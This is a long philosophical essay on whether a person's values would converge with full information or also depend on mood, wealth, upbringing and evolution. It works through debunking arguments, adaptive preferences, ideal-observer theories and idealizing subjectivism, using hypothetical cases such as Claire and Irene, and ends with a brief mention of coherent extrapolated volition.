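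Whether people copied elite parents or misread them matters for the premise that values depend only on information. If people value time with children partly because they misunderstand why elite parents changed, they are making the same kind of mistake as the people on the telephone who blamed their lives for a gloom caused by the rain, and learning the facts could correct it. If they came to value it because they admired those parents, without any false belief about them, there may be no mistake to correct. Researchers could test this by telling some parents how money and smaller families changed the way rich people raise children, then asking whether they still think badly of parents who spend less time with theirs.

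## Whether such influences make values truer

Claire, a hypothetical architect, was angry about inequality at twenty-five. She then worked for ten years in a very rich city, where she walked to work past tents and sports cars. She knows as much about poverty as she did before, but the sight of it hardly moves her now, and she cares less about inequality for its own sake.

Suppose she hasn't learned anything that would explain the change in her values. We might think that living among rich people has corrupted her judgement, and so discount what she now cares about. We might instead think it has helped her see how much inequality matters. Or we might think she has simply changed, as people lose their taste for sweet food, and that neither set of values is closer to the truth.

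### Beliefs that depend on where a person studied

The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about his beliefs. As Vavova recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he probably did so because he had studied at Oxford, since studying there is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

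Upbringing raises the same worry. According to a review in Commonweal, Cohen grew up in a working-class communist family in Montreal in the 1940s. He became a prominent defender of equality, and perhaps he wouldn't have if his parents had been bankers. If causes like these discredit a value, they discredit Cohen's concern for equality as well as Claire's loss of it.

Cohen offered an argument that it is irrational to keep a belief once we know that we hold it rather than a rival belief because of our upbringing. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, claims that the argument is fallacious, and points out that if it were right, people would have to abandon many of their religious and other beliefs. Vavova agrees that such influences can't always be a reason to give up a belief, since every belief is shaped by some. But she thinks they sometimes are, and tries to say when.

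In her main example, people watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. They find the data compelling. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in the video primed half of them to interpret the data in a particular way, but don't say which half. The data would have seemed compelling to a participant whether or not she was primed, so she can't reasonably infer from this that she was in the unprimed half. If unprimed people read such data correctly 90% of the time and primed people only 50% of the time, she should be about 70% confident in her conclusion.

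According to Vavova's principle, a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. The reason must not depend on the belief or on the arguments that led her to it. Cohen probably has such a reason. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, yet their graduates disagreed, so something must have misled at least one group, possibly his. He would have less reason to worry if he knew that Harvard students tended to adopt the opinions of an unusually charismatic professor there.

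To discount her new values on this principle, Claire needs an independent reason to think that living among rich people makes someone a worse judge of inequality. She can't just say that rich people care too little about inequality, because that assumes her old values were right. But she might cite the negotiations over the injured motorcyclist, in which each side's idea of a fair payment favoured that side. If people tend to think that what benefits them is fair, Claire should be suspicious of her new view, since she now benefits from inequality. She should also be somewhat suspicious of the view she held at twenty-five, if she stood to gain from redistribution then.

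The principle doesn't settle whether to keep a belief so basic that all of a person's other beliefs rest on it, because once she sets it aside she has nothing left to judge her reliability with. Some values may be this basic, at least in relation to a person's other values. If Claire sets aside every view she has about what matters, she can't say which conditions are good for judging what matters. A stricter principle would require her to give up any belief for which she lacks independent reason to think she is reliable. Vavova rejects it because it leads to general scepticism, but someone who wants to discredit every value that depends on a person's state would need something like it.

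Learning about an influence may matter even when it doesn't justify giving up a belief. Yarandi (2023) discusses such "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. Claire might keep her new view of inequality but decide not to vote based on it until she has spent some time away from the city.

### Natural selection as an influence on values

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief or value loses support because its cause has no connection with its truth. The best-known example about values is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are valuable independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

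Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks, for example, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and creatures with the opposite tendency would have left few descendants. She thinks people inherit simpler tendencies shaped by natural selection, such as an urge to protect their offspring, rather than whole moral judgements, and that these tendencies then influence the judgements they make. If we had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that killing another man's infant was sometimes called for, and our considered moral views would probably have been different too.

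A realist then has to explain how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by luck. If the realist says that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths, she is offering a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. Caring about their children leads people to feed and protect them, which helps the children survive whether or not they are truly valuable. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface also helps survival without any perception of what is good.

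One reply is that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street answers that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, so if natural selection has pushed all of them in directions unrelated to the truth, the values we rely on are distorted too. This is a problem for anyone who expects careful thought to remove the effects of a person's state. When Claire thinks about inequality, she weighs it against other values, such as comfort and achievement, and ten years in the city may have changed how much she cares about those as well.

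Street says that one could make the same argument about any other cause of our values that meets two conditions. The cause must influence our values so widely that they would be unreliable if it distorted them, and there must be a better scientific explanation of its effect than that it helps us recognise what is valuable. A bitter drink fails the first condition, because it barely changes anyone's moral judgements. Money alone may fail it too, judging by the moral views of Swedish lottery winners. Growing up in a particular culture or in a prosperous age is a more plausible candidate.

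The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) explains a common response to Street's argument, which is that if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Critics find the second conclusion much harder to accept, because what the evidence gives us reason to believe doesn't seem to depend on our attitudes. Street writes in a note that she thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief, so she would accept this conclusion.

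*The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents a dilemma for people who use evolution to cast doubt on our moral beliefs. Either we have no reason to worry about these beliefs, or we have a reason but can correct them ourselves. This seems plausible for some influences. For example, because we already think that strangers' suffering matters, we can recognise and correct a bias towards our own group. But a realist who gives this reply relies on some of her present values, and Street's challenge was to explain why she should trust those values.

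Street finds it far-fetched that our values are mostly false, and rejects realism to avoid that conclusion. She thinks that what is valuable depends on our evaluative attitudes, whatever caused them. We can still make mistakes. On one such view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would no longer think so after testing all his values against each other. So a value's origin discredits it only if its truth doesn't depend on us.

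### Emotions, moods and social positions that reveal something

Some philosophers, such as Christine Tappolet, think emotions are perceptions of value. Someone who fears a dog perceives it as dangerous, much as they see it as brown. On this view, Claire's anger at twenty-five may have let her perceive an injustice, and losing it meant losing a way of perceiving injustice.

But a loss of feeling can also improve a person's judgement. A student nurse may be horrified by an open wound, while a nurse with ten years' experience feels almost nothing and can better judge how serious it is. We know that the experienced nurse judges better because we can check which patients recover. Newcomers to the city feel Claire's anger more strongly, but we have no comparable check to tell us whether they see the injustice more clearly or overreact.

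Emotions also differ from perceptions in needing reasons. If someone asks why you think the dog is brown, you can say that you see it. If they ask why you think it is dangerous, saying that you are afraid isn't enough, and you would point to its teeth or its growling. Michael Brady argues in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that emotions help mainly by making us look for such reasons. But in that case the growling justifies the belief, and the fear was useful for getting information that a calm person could also get.

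The same is true of much of standpoint theory. Standpoint theorists hold that people in disadvantaged positions can come to understand some things about society better than the people above them. A cleaner has to know what annoys her employer, for example, while the employer can manage without knowing much about her. Nancy Hartsock, who helped to found the theory in the 1980s, thought that a group had to achieve this understanding through struggle and didn't get it automatically from its position.

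Most of what the cleaner knows is information, such as which rules her employer ignores and what it is like when guests talk as if she weren't in the room. If the employer could learn all this by listening to her, their different positions would make no difference under full information. On a stronger version of the theory, the cleaner also gives these facts their proper importance. That needs another argument, because hardship can distort priorities as well as correct them. Someone afraid of eviction may be right about what fear is like but think too little about anything beyond next month.

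Low mood might reveal something too. Turner (2024), in *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations*, argues that natural selection gave us the capacity for low mood, including depression, because it stops us from using resources when we are less likely than usual to gain enough to justify it. Other researchers think low mood evolved to reduce social risks, or to help us avoid and recover from disease.

On Turner's theory, a low mood could be a sign of poor prospects. Suppose Marta, the violinist, still values a concert at 6, television at 3 and the effort of going out at 2. If she has a 90% chance of enjoying the concert, going is worth 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, so she goes. If the chance is only 30%, going is worth −0.2, so she stays at home. If a low mood were an accurate sign of the lower chance, it would improve her decision without changing what she valued.

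But a cheerful Marta could know the same odds. And if her depression makes her stop caring about music, the theory is no reason to think music has become less valuable. According to the theory, low mood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which it could have done without showing them what was worth having.

So when a state reveals something, we can usually describe what it reveals as information. This supports the information-only premise, because a person could keep the information after leaving the state. The exception would be a value that someone can appreciate only while in a certain state. If only an angry person can fully grasp what is wrong with inequality, a calm person lacks something even when she has all the facts. We would then need independent evidence that she lacks it, as with Nadia's weaker loyalty to her neighbours.

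### Changes that are neither true nor false

Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?* is a podcast conversation between the philosopher Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson. Callard describes valuing something as a set of dispositions, a view she thinks is correct but doesn't present as her own. A person who values a thing tends to believe that it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as grief at losing it. The belief alone isn't enough, so Callard doesn't value square dancing herself, because although she thinks it is valuable and is glad it exists, she has no interest in doing it.

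According to Callard, to doubt something is to ask whether it is true. She suggests that perhaps only beliefs can be doubted. If so, we can't straightforwardly doubt a value, because belief is just one part of it. Claire may still believe inequality is as bad as she ever thought, but no longer want to do anything about it or feel angry when she sees it. Her loss of desire and anger might then be regrettable without being an error.

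Hanson thinks we can question values in many of the ways we question beliefs. We can check whether our choices in similar cases are consistent, or whether a value leads to results that horrify us. We have to hold some values fixed while we test others, but the same is true of beliefs. Callard replies that such tests bring only shallow changes, because they stop at whatever a person cares about most.

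Hanson and Callard also disagree about changes that come from the people around us. Hanson points out that we tend to absorb our companions' values, so we can change our values by choosing our company. Callard thinks this is more like taking a pill, because our values change without our trying to see what is valuable. She thinks that when people change their values properly, they are trying to make them represent more accurately what is valuable. So she thinks truth is relevant to values, even though she denies that we can doubt them as we doubt beliefs.

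In her view, people mostly do this by coming to appreciate something more, and other concerns then fade. As a student she collected books, but she lost interest in owning them when she realised that she loved them for their ideas. We could ask whether something like this happened to Claire. If she came to care deeply about the city's buildings and had less attention left for inequality, she could tell us what she now sees in them, but she would have nothing to tell us if her concern about inequality just faded.

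In another episode, *Aspiration* from Minds Almost Meeting, Callard says that someone who has learned to love Paris comes home able to explain what is wonderful about it. Hanson replies that the visitor may only have discovered that she was the sort of person who likes Paris. Callard compares this to telling a geometry student that he was always the sort of person who accepted a theorem, when he had to learn it. The comparison supports her view only if there is something to learn about the value of Paris, as there is in geometry. Otherwise, either Hanson's description is just as good, or the visitor's tastes changed and there was nothing for her to discover.

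L. A. Paul discusses larger changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, both teach a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way and change what she cares about most. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire, and that all your friends who have done it say they love it and wouldn't go back. But becoming vampires may have given them the preferences by which they now judge it, so you can't tell from their satisfaction whether it would be better by your current standards. Paul suggests that we can instead base such choices on whether we want to discover what we would become.

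The lesson applies to Claire's colleagues, who told her when she arrived that she would get used to the tents. They were right, and they may be content that they got used to them too, but this is no evidence that people who are used to the tents judge inequality better.

Sometimes it seems clear that neither the earlier nor the later attitude is mistaken. Street imagines a patient who hates the sensation caused by his broken leg until a drug makes him enjoy the same sensation. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but Street finds it implausible that he is mistaken to enjoy the sensation. The drug changed what was good for him without giving him any information.

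A realist could accept this, since she may think that enjoyment is good and that the drug provided some. The case is also special because the sensation affects only the patient. If a drug made Claire stop minding that other people sleep in tents, they would be just as cold. So even someone who thinks that a person's own good depends on her attitudes may deny that the importance of other people's suffering depends on Claire's attitudes.

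### Wanting less under deprivation and more under wealth

People who have little often come to want little. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on this subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. He wrote about people whose wants shrink to fit their options without their noticing or intending it, and distinguished them from people who deliberately train themselves to be content with what they have. Philosophers now call wants that adjust to a person's options adaptive preferences.

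Amartya Sen used this to criticise theories that measure how well someone's life is going by whether she gets what she wants. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so they could appear to be doing well on those theories. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of India whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it.

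The programme presumably gave the women information, so a defender of a full-information account can say that they would always have wanted clean water if they had known more. But that reply doesn't work for a woman who might know exactly what education would have given her, and have stopped wanting it because wanting it was painful.

Her contentment seems suspect because she stopped wanting an education when it was out of reach, and would probably have done so however good the education was. This is an independent reason, of the kind Vavova asks for, not to treat her lack of desire as evidence that education is worth little to her.

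But people's wants also grow to fit their options. A man with a modest income is satisfied with his flat. Ten years later he is rich and would feel deprived without a second house by the sea. He might have come to want the house because he could afford it and his friends had one, however little it added to his life. If the poor woman's contentment is not evidence about the value of education, then his desire is not evidence about the value of a second house. Yet people rarely question the desires of the rich in this way.

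One reason may be that mistakes about the poor woman do more harm. If a government believes that she wants nothing, it has an excuse to give her nothing, while nobody is likely to neglect the rich man because he wants a second house. That is a good reason to be more careful with her case, but it doesn't show that his desires are more accurate.

Another reason is that the rich man has lived with and without money, so he may have learned something. Elster suggested a test for this: wants that have merely followed a person's options should change back when the options do, while wants that come from learning should last. If the man loses his fortune and is soon content with a flat again, his desire for the house probably depended on being able to afford it. The test isn't perfect, because he might remember how good the house was but, like the woman who gave up on education, stop wanting it because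 wanting it was painful.

The most important reason is probably that we already believe clean water and education are important and second houses are not. Nussbaum makes this kind of judgement explicit by listing things that everyone should be able to have or do, such as being healthy and having adequate food. Serene Khader does the same in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She worries about preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that were formed in conditions that were bad for it, and that the person would probably give up under better conditions. She also warns that many women who seem to accept deprivation are making sensible bargains. A wife who eats last may value her health as much as anyone, but need her husband's family to protect her.

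On both accounts, how the woman's preference arose doesn't by itself make it mistaken. It explains why she doesn't want something that we have other grounds for thinking she needs. These accounts don't help much with Claire's case, because she is flourishing in comfortable conditions and her indifference does her no obvious harm. We could extend Khader's definition to preferences that people form in privileged conditions and that interfere with others' basic flourishing. But to apply the extended definition, we would have to know how much other people's deprivation should matter to Claire, which is what she has changed her mind about.

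### Judging Claire's change

Suppose that realism is true and that, on a scale from 0 to 10, inequality deserves a weight of 6. Claire's concern has fallen from 8 to 3, so she was wrong by 2 and is now wrong by 3. If inequality deserves a weight of 4 instead, she was wrong by 4 and is now wrong by 1. So ten years among the rich could have made her values truer even if their effect on her had nothing to do with the truth. But this would be luck, like the drifting boat's arrival in Bermuda, and would give her no reason to trust her new view more than her old one.

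A realist who thinks that emotions perceive value might try to show that Claire has lost something by asking her to describe the people she passed that morning. If Claire can't, she may have stopped noticing them. If a month of volunteering at a shelter then brought her anger back, that would suggest she had been missing information. If she can describe them in detail and still feels nothing, the realist can say that she has become blind to the injustice, but someone else could say that she has overcome an excessive reaction.

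If what Claire should value depends instead on which of her attitudes would survive when she tests them against each other, then it matters what she thinks of the change. If she is ashamed of it and wishes the tents still made her angry, she has lost something by her own standards. One could even say she still values equality and has only become worse at feeling it, although this is less convincing if she has also stopped giving money and no longer cares who wins elections.

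Or she may have no regrets. If her reduced concern fits with everything else she cares about, on this view she isn't mistaken. But at twenty-five her stronger concern may have fitted equally well with what she cared about then, in which case she wasn't mistaken then either. If the city changed most of her values together, they could fit each other at both ages, and testing them for consistency would give her no reason to go back.

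The two Claires can therefore both be right if value depends on the attitudes of the person who holds it. If there is an independent fact about how much inequality matters, at most one of them is right. A realist who wants to know which of them is closer to the truth has to say what circumstances make someone a good judge of inequality, and she can't choose those circumstances just because they lead people to the answer she already believes.

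## Whether an ideal judge can be given the right mood and circumstances

Several philosophers have tried to describe a good judge's circumstances as well as the information he needs. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly. He is also disinterested, with no personal stake in the matter, and dispassionate, with no feelings directed at particular people, such as jealousy or personal hatred. In other respects he is normal. The reference site of EPFL, a Swiss university, gives a similar formula, in which the person judging is impartial and "in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal".

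In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls started from what he called considered judgements. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He thought the usual excuses for mistakes don't apply to the judgements that remain.

These conditions deal with some of the earlier cases. Nadia at thirty was afraid of eviction, so Rawls would give less weight to what she thought then. He would also be wary of Claire's new view of inequality, because she now benefits from it. But removing a person's stake doesn't settle how much money an ideal judge should have. A rich judge and a poor one with nothing to gain from a tax law in a country they will never visit may still disagree about it because of the lives they have led. Firth's observer could have a normal income, but an income that is normal in Sweden is rare in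 Pakistan.

If we instead imagine an observer without wealth, temperament or upbringing, it is hard to see why he would care about anything. He would know that a famine was killing people, but nothing in him would make him care.

### Why a calm person should outrank an angry one

Irene, a hypothetical painter, loses her brother in an accident at a factory that ignored safety rules. Over the following year she is sometimes calm, sometimes grieving and sometimes angry. Suppose that she has full information and reasons without error throughout, and that her concerns still differ, on a scale from 0 to 10:

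| What Irene cares about | Calm | Grieving | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her painting | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Her family | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Safety for factory workers | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Nobody knows whether differences like these would remain if a real person had full information. But a theory that gives authority to the calm Irene should explain why she has it.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) makes this difficult for anyone who thinks that our attitudes create value. His example, which Sobel quotes, is a watch. Charging its battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show the right time. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct, and charging the battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if painting matters only because Irene cares about it, there is no independent fact for her to get wrong when she is angry.

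Angry people make other mistakes too. Without full information, an angry Irene might rush to sue the factory's owner without noticing that a complaint to the inspectors would protect the workers sooner. This is a good reason for an ordinary person to calm down, and it probably explains much of our trust in calm people. But it gives us no reason to trust the calm Irene in the table over the angry one, who has full information and so already knows that the inspectors would act faster.

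The philosopher David Lewis defended idealization by appealing to how people decide. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our opinion more afterwards. We may also trust it more after sleeping on a decision. Enoch replies that people do these things because they implicitly believe in independent values, perhaps wrongly, and think such conditions help to detect them. Someone who rejects independent values can't appeal to the practice as it stands.

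Enoch does allow that she could openly revise the practice, keeping the habit of idealizing and dropping the belief behind it, and he concedes that his argument doesn't refute such a theory. But ordinary practice doesn't always favour calm. We tell people to wait until their anger passes before they send a letter, but we might worry about a woman who felt nothing at her brother's funeral. Anyone revising the practice would have to decide which of these reactions to keep.

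Enoch also suspects that theorists idealize because their theories would otherwise give implausible answers. Sobel doubts this, since anyone who wanted to rig a theory would hardly choose a fully informed advisor, whose wishes are so hard to discover. That is a fair defence of requiring full information, but it works less well for requiring calm. We have a reasonable idea of what people want when they are calm, so a theorist who liked those answers could require calm to get them.

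### What an accurate understanding leaves open

Sobel's main answer to Enoch is that we idealize so that a person understands what an option would be like. If a woman wants to marry someone because she wrongly imagines that they are compatible, she in a sense does not want the marriage she would actually have. Correcting her desire requires only ordinary facts about the marriage, not an independent fact about what she ought to want.

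He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry for each one. They could do all this without having any opinion about which flavour should win.

But being equally hungry when she tastes each flavour doesn't settle how hungry she should be. Suppose she rates chocolate at 8 and lemon at 6 when she is hungry, and chocolate at 3 and lemon at 5 after a large meal. Equally fair tests would favour chocolate before dinner and lemon after it, and she wouldn't be mistaken about either flavour in either test.

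Sobel could reply that chocolate before dinner and chocolate after dinner are different options. If she is choosing a dessert, the testers should give her dinner first. This reply works for ice cream because her hunger changes the experience she is choosing. Irene's anger changes how much she cares about factory workers, but it doesn't change how safe they are. She can picture the factory with perfect accuracy in all three moods, so we can't use accuracy to decide which mood to prefer. Wealth raises the same problem, since Claire may have understood equally well at both ages what it is like to sleep in a tent.

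In *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), Sobel adds that an idealization shouldn't assume from the start that some things are worthier of desire than others. This condition might help, but a theory could meet it and still give authority to whatever a person wants on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin. Sobel thinks choosing such circumstances is arbitrary because they don't help reveal the person's genuine concerns.

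A defender of calm could say that grief and anger hide concerns Irene still has, since she goes back to painting when those emotions fade. But perhaps grief reveals how much she has always loved her family, and she takes them for granted when calm. Her behaviour before the accident would be some evidence. If she often meant to visit her parents and regretted not going, grief may have revealed an existing concern. If she rarely thought about them, grief more likely strengthened her concern.

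Sobel says that people can be wrong about which procedure reveals their genuine concerns, so Irene's opinion wouldn't settle which one does. But searching for the right procedure assumes that she has one set of genuine concerns that stays the same in all three moods. She may instead care about different things in different moods, and then calm would reveal only what she cares about when she is calm.

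The dispute has continued since 2009, with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* answering Sobel's reply. In a talk at the University of Michigan, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealization can differ in a subjectivist theory. Information and calm seem to play different roles. Information corrects Irene's picture of what she wants, whereas choosing calm settles which of several accurate responses counts. Sobel gives a good reason to want the information, but wanting calm as well requires a further reason.

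### Four ways to choose a state

A theorist could look for a general rule. She could fix a normal or calm state, keep only the values that a person holds in every state, average across the states, or let the actual person choose. For Irene, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Painting | Family | Workers' safety | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the calm state | 9 | 6 | 4 | Painting |
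| Keep what she holds in every state | 0 | 2 | 3 | Workers' safety |
| Average the three states | 3.3 | 6 | 5.3 | Family |
| Let Irene choose a state | 9, 1 or 0 | 6, 10 or 2 | 4, 3 or 9 | Depends on her choice |

Colour offers some support for fixing a normal state. In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako answers Enoch partly by arguing that we can idealize the responses that count even if colours depend on how we respond to things. For example, we might say that a tomato is red if it looks red to ordinary people in daylight. This doesn't require daylight to help us detect a colour that exists independently of how things look.

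But hardly anyone objects to judging tomatoes by daylight instead of candlelight, and most people agree about colours once they use the same light. The angry Irene does object to judging her life by her calm hours, because her painting would then count for more than twice as much as the lives of factory workers. A convention can't settle a dispute like this the way it settles a tomato's colour, because the people involved care which convention we adopt.

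It is normal to grieve after a brother's death, so a normal state is not always a calm one. We could say that the relevant state is the one Irene was in before the accident. Her loss would then not change what she should value, which seems right if grief distorts her judgement but wrong if it has taught her to care about something she had neglected.

We can avoid this choice by keeping only the values Irene holds in every state. Nobody can dismiss a value as the product of a passing mood if she has it in every mood. In the table, this rule gives each concern the lowest weight it has in any state. That leaves Irene with 5 points of concern in total, compared with 19 when she is calm. If we count a concern as a value only when its weight is at least 5, she has no values left.

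The rule also ranks her concerns strangely. Workers' safety comes first, although it comes last when she is calm and second when she is grieving. It comes first because each of her other two concerns drops further in at least one state. If we added one more state, in which Irene is depressed in the way that reduces all of Marta's concerns to zero, no value would pass the test. We could leave depression out, but then we would need to know which states count, and the rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

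Averaging uses all three states and keeps more of Irene's concerns. The table counts each state equally, but suppose Irene is calm for 80% of the year, grieving for 10% and angry for 10%. If we weight each state by how long it lasts, painting scores 7.3, family 6 and workers' safety 4.4, so painting comes first. This seems fairer in one way, since she is calm for most of her life. But a strong feeling may deserve more weight than its duration gives it, and if a person spent most of her life afraid, this method would mostly give her the values she has when afraid.

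It is also unclear whether a 9 in one mood means the same as a 9 in another. Anger might make everything feel more urgent to Irene, or make her lose interest in everything except its target. Suppose we instead divide 100 points among her values in each mood, in proportion to the weights she gives them in that mood. Family gets about 32 points when she is calm, 71 when she is grieving and 18 when she is angry, while workers' safety gets 21, 21 and 82. The averages are about 40 for family and 41 for workers' safety, so workers' safety now ranks above family. Irene could know everything about factories and families and still not know which method to use.

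Sobel explains that some subjectivists think we can judge how well a life goes by how strong the person's desires are and how far the life satisfies them, provided the desires rest on accurate information. These subjectivists don't need to imagine a single, fully informed self who fits many different lives into one mind. But the strength of Irene's desires depends on her mood, so they still have to explain how to add up what she wants at different times.

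### When there are too many ideal selves

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) defends letting the person choose. He argues that idealization produces many ideal selves who disagree, even if each has full information and coherent values. His example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and stimulating work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With more information she might become a conservationist on an island, a climate scientist in New York or a banker investing in green technology in Brussels.

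She might also become a violent eco-terrorist. If she would find that life exciting and full of purpose, her desires alone may not rule it out. The terrorist would despise the conservationist for doing so little, and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist. Both are idealized versions of the same woman. They differ in how her desires have developed, not just in mood, but they raise the same question: which one should she listen to?

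One suggestion is to prefer the ideal self closest to the actual person. Horne rejects this because it gives special authority to the person's starting point. People idealize because they may be mistaken about what they want, and all of Greenie's ideal selves are equally versions of her. His objection also counts against letting an advisor keep the person's current mood and wealth.

Horne also considers having Irene's three states vote. If each votes for its favourite concern, they tie, because each has a different favourite. Under a method called the Borda count, each state instead ranks the three concerns, giving 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and none to the last. Family then gets 4 points, workers' safety 3 and painting 2, so family wins.

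Horne expects that some voting method could overcome most technical problems, but he objects that few people could work out the result in time to act on it. He adds that even if people knew the result, it might not convince any of them or give them a motive to follow it, because the selves who voted for an option could have had incompatible reasons.

Horne therefore proposes that we should do what a particular ideal self would want us to do, the one we would choose if we knew about all our possible ideal selves. That self acts like a trustee, who looks after someone's interests without having to follow her every wish. The actual person is completely free to choose the trustee.

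Horne sees no reason why the actual person's preferences shouldn't decide between ideal selves who are equally well informed and coherent. This may seem odd, since the point of idealizing is to correct for the person's ignorance and inconsistency, but Horne answers that each ideal self has already corrected for those faults. He also points out that people do something similar when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

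This is a plausible account of how Greenie might choose a career. It works less well for Irene, because she has to choose while she is in some mood. She might entrust her life to the painter when she is calm, but when she is angry she might think the painter has forgotten her brother, and choose the campaigner. Horne says his solution depends on the actual person responding to the choice in a determinate way, and that otherwise the original problem would remain. Irene might give a definite answer every day, but not always the same one.

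Horne could accept this result. He thinks a person's ideal selves at a later time take account of the commitments she has made since, and that switching to a new commitment isn't always a mistake. What Irene should do would then depend partly on when she chose and how she had acted on that choice. But she can't use Horne's proposal to work out today which of her moods to trust when she chooses.

### Who chooses the conditions

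Suppose Irene believes she sees things most clearly at three in the morning, when she can't sleep. If this belief were enough to make her values at that hour authoritative, her opinion about moods would have more authority than her concern for painting or her family, and it isn't obvious why it should. She also couldn't be mistaken about which hour to trust. Yet if she noticed that she always despised her friends at three in the morning, she might reasonably take this as a sign that she shouldn't trust that hour.

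To allow for such mistakes, a theory could ask which conditions Irene would choose under better conditions. But this is circular until we say what the better conditions are. Irene may recommend calm when she is calm, but insist when she is angry that only anger does justice to her brother's death. Being in a state can even cause someone to approve of it, as becoming a vampire may do in L. A. Paul's example.

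We could have further versions of Irene check the first one's choice, and still more versions check theirs. This might catch many errors, but each group of checkers would be in some mood and have a limited time to think, and someone could always ask whether they should have had a different mood or more time. That question would hardly matter if every group reached the same conclusion, but if they kept disagreeing, we would have to stop somewhere, and no fact about Irene seems to determine where we should stop.

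A theorist could accept that some questions have no single answer. All three Irenes care at least a little about workers' safety and about her family, so by all their standards she would be making a mistake if she sacrificed both for something none of them cared about. This theory is more modest than many people wanted, but it could still rule out such choices, even though it would not determine whether she should paint or campaign.

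Some people sympathetic to idealizing subjectivism go further and conclude that a person must partly choose which of her hypothetical selves to listen to, and that in choosing she is deciding who to be as well as finding out who she already is. Irene can consult her calm, grieving and angry selves as she would consult three friends. She might decide to keep painting and give half of what she earns to a campaign for safer factories, even if none of them would have proposed exactly that.

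This removes the need to find one state with authority over all the others. But it means Irene's calm self can't simply correct her angry one. If she stops campaigning, she can say she has decided not to live by her anger, but not that she was wrong, when angry, about how much the campaign mattered. And Claire could choose to heed a wealthy, contented version of herself who hardly notices the tents. If that version has all the facts, someone who thinks Claire has chosen badly can point to the people sleeping in the tents, but not to a neutral ideal that Claire has failed to follow.

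## What follows for arguments that reflection makes people agree

If a fully informed Irene can have different priorities when she is calm than when she is angry, there is little reason to expect full information to give two strangers the same priorities. Several writers still expect, or at least hope, that people who reflected well enough would agree, but none of them relies on information alone.

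### What Smith and Parfit expect

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argues that to say there is a reason to do something in a certain situation is to say that all fully rational people would want it done then. If fully rational people would want different things, there would be no reasons of this kind. Being fully rational requires true beliefs and desires that form a coherent whole.

Smith's theory allows for some effects of a person's state. Fully rational people could all want an exhausted nurse to go home and a rested one to stay, because tiredness is part of the nurse's situation. The theory faces a problem only if fully rational people would want different things for the same nurse depending on how tired they themselves were.

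Smith thinks we have some evidence that people would converge. Moral arguments often end in agreement, and he points out that argument helped settle disputes over slavery and women's rights that once looked permanent. But the societies that settled them were also growing richer and safer, so argument may not have been the only cause. And since 1981, values in different countries have moved further apart on most of the questions in the surveys that Jackson and Medvedev studied.

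In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit thought that there are truths about what matters that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. He hoped that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about them in ideal conditions, where people know the relevant facts, use the same concepts, have thought carefully about the arguments and are free of distorting influences. If people would still disagree deeply in those conditions, it would be harder to believe that we can recognise such truths.

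Parfit can discount what someone thinks when she is terrified, because his conditions exclude distorting influences. But, like a realist judging the two Claires, he has to identify those influences without relying on which conclusion the person reaches, because otherwise people in ideal conditions would agree by definition.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want under better conditions, and act on the wishes they would then share. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, so someone who wants to help him shouldn't simply hand him box A.

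Fred is wrong about the boxes only because he lacks information. But in Yudkowsky's full formula, people would also think faster, have grown up together for longer, and be "more the people we wished we were". The last two conditions go beyond information.

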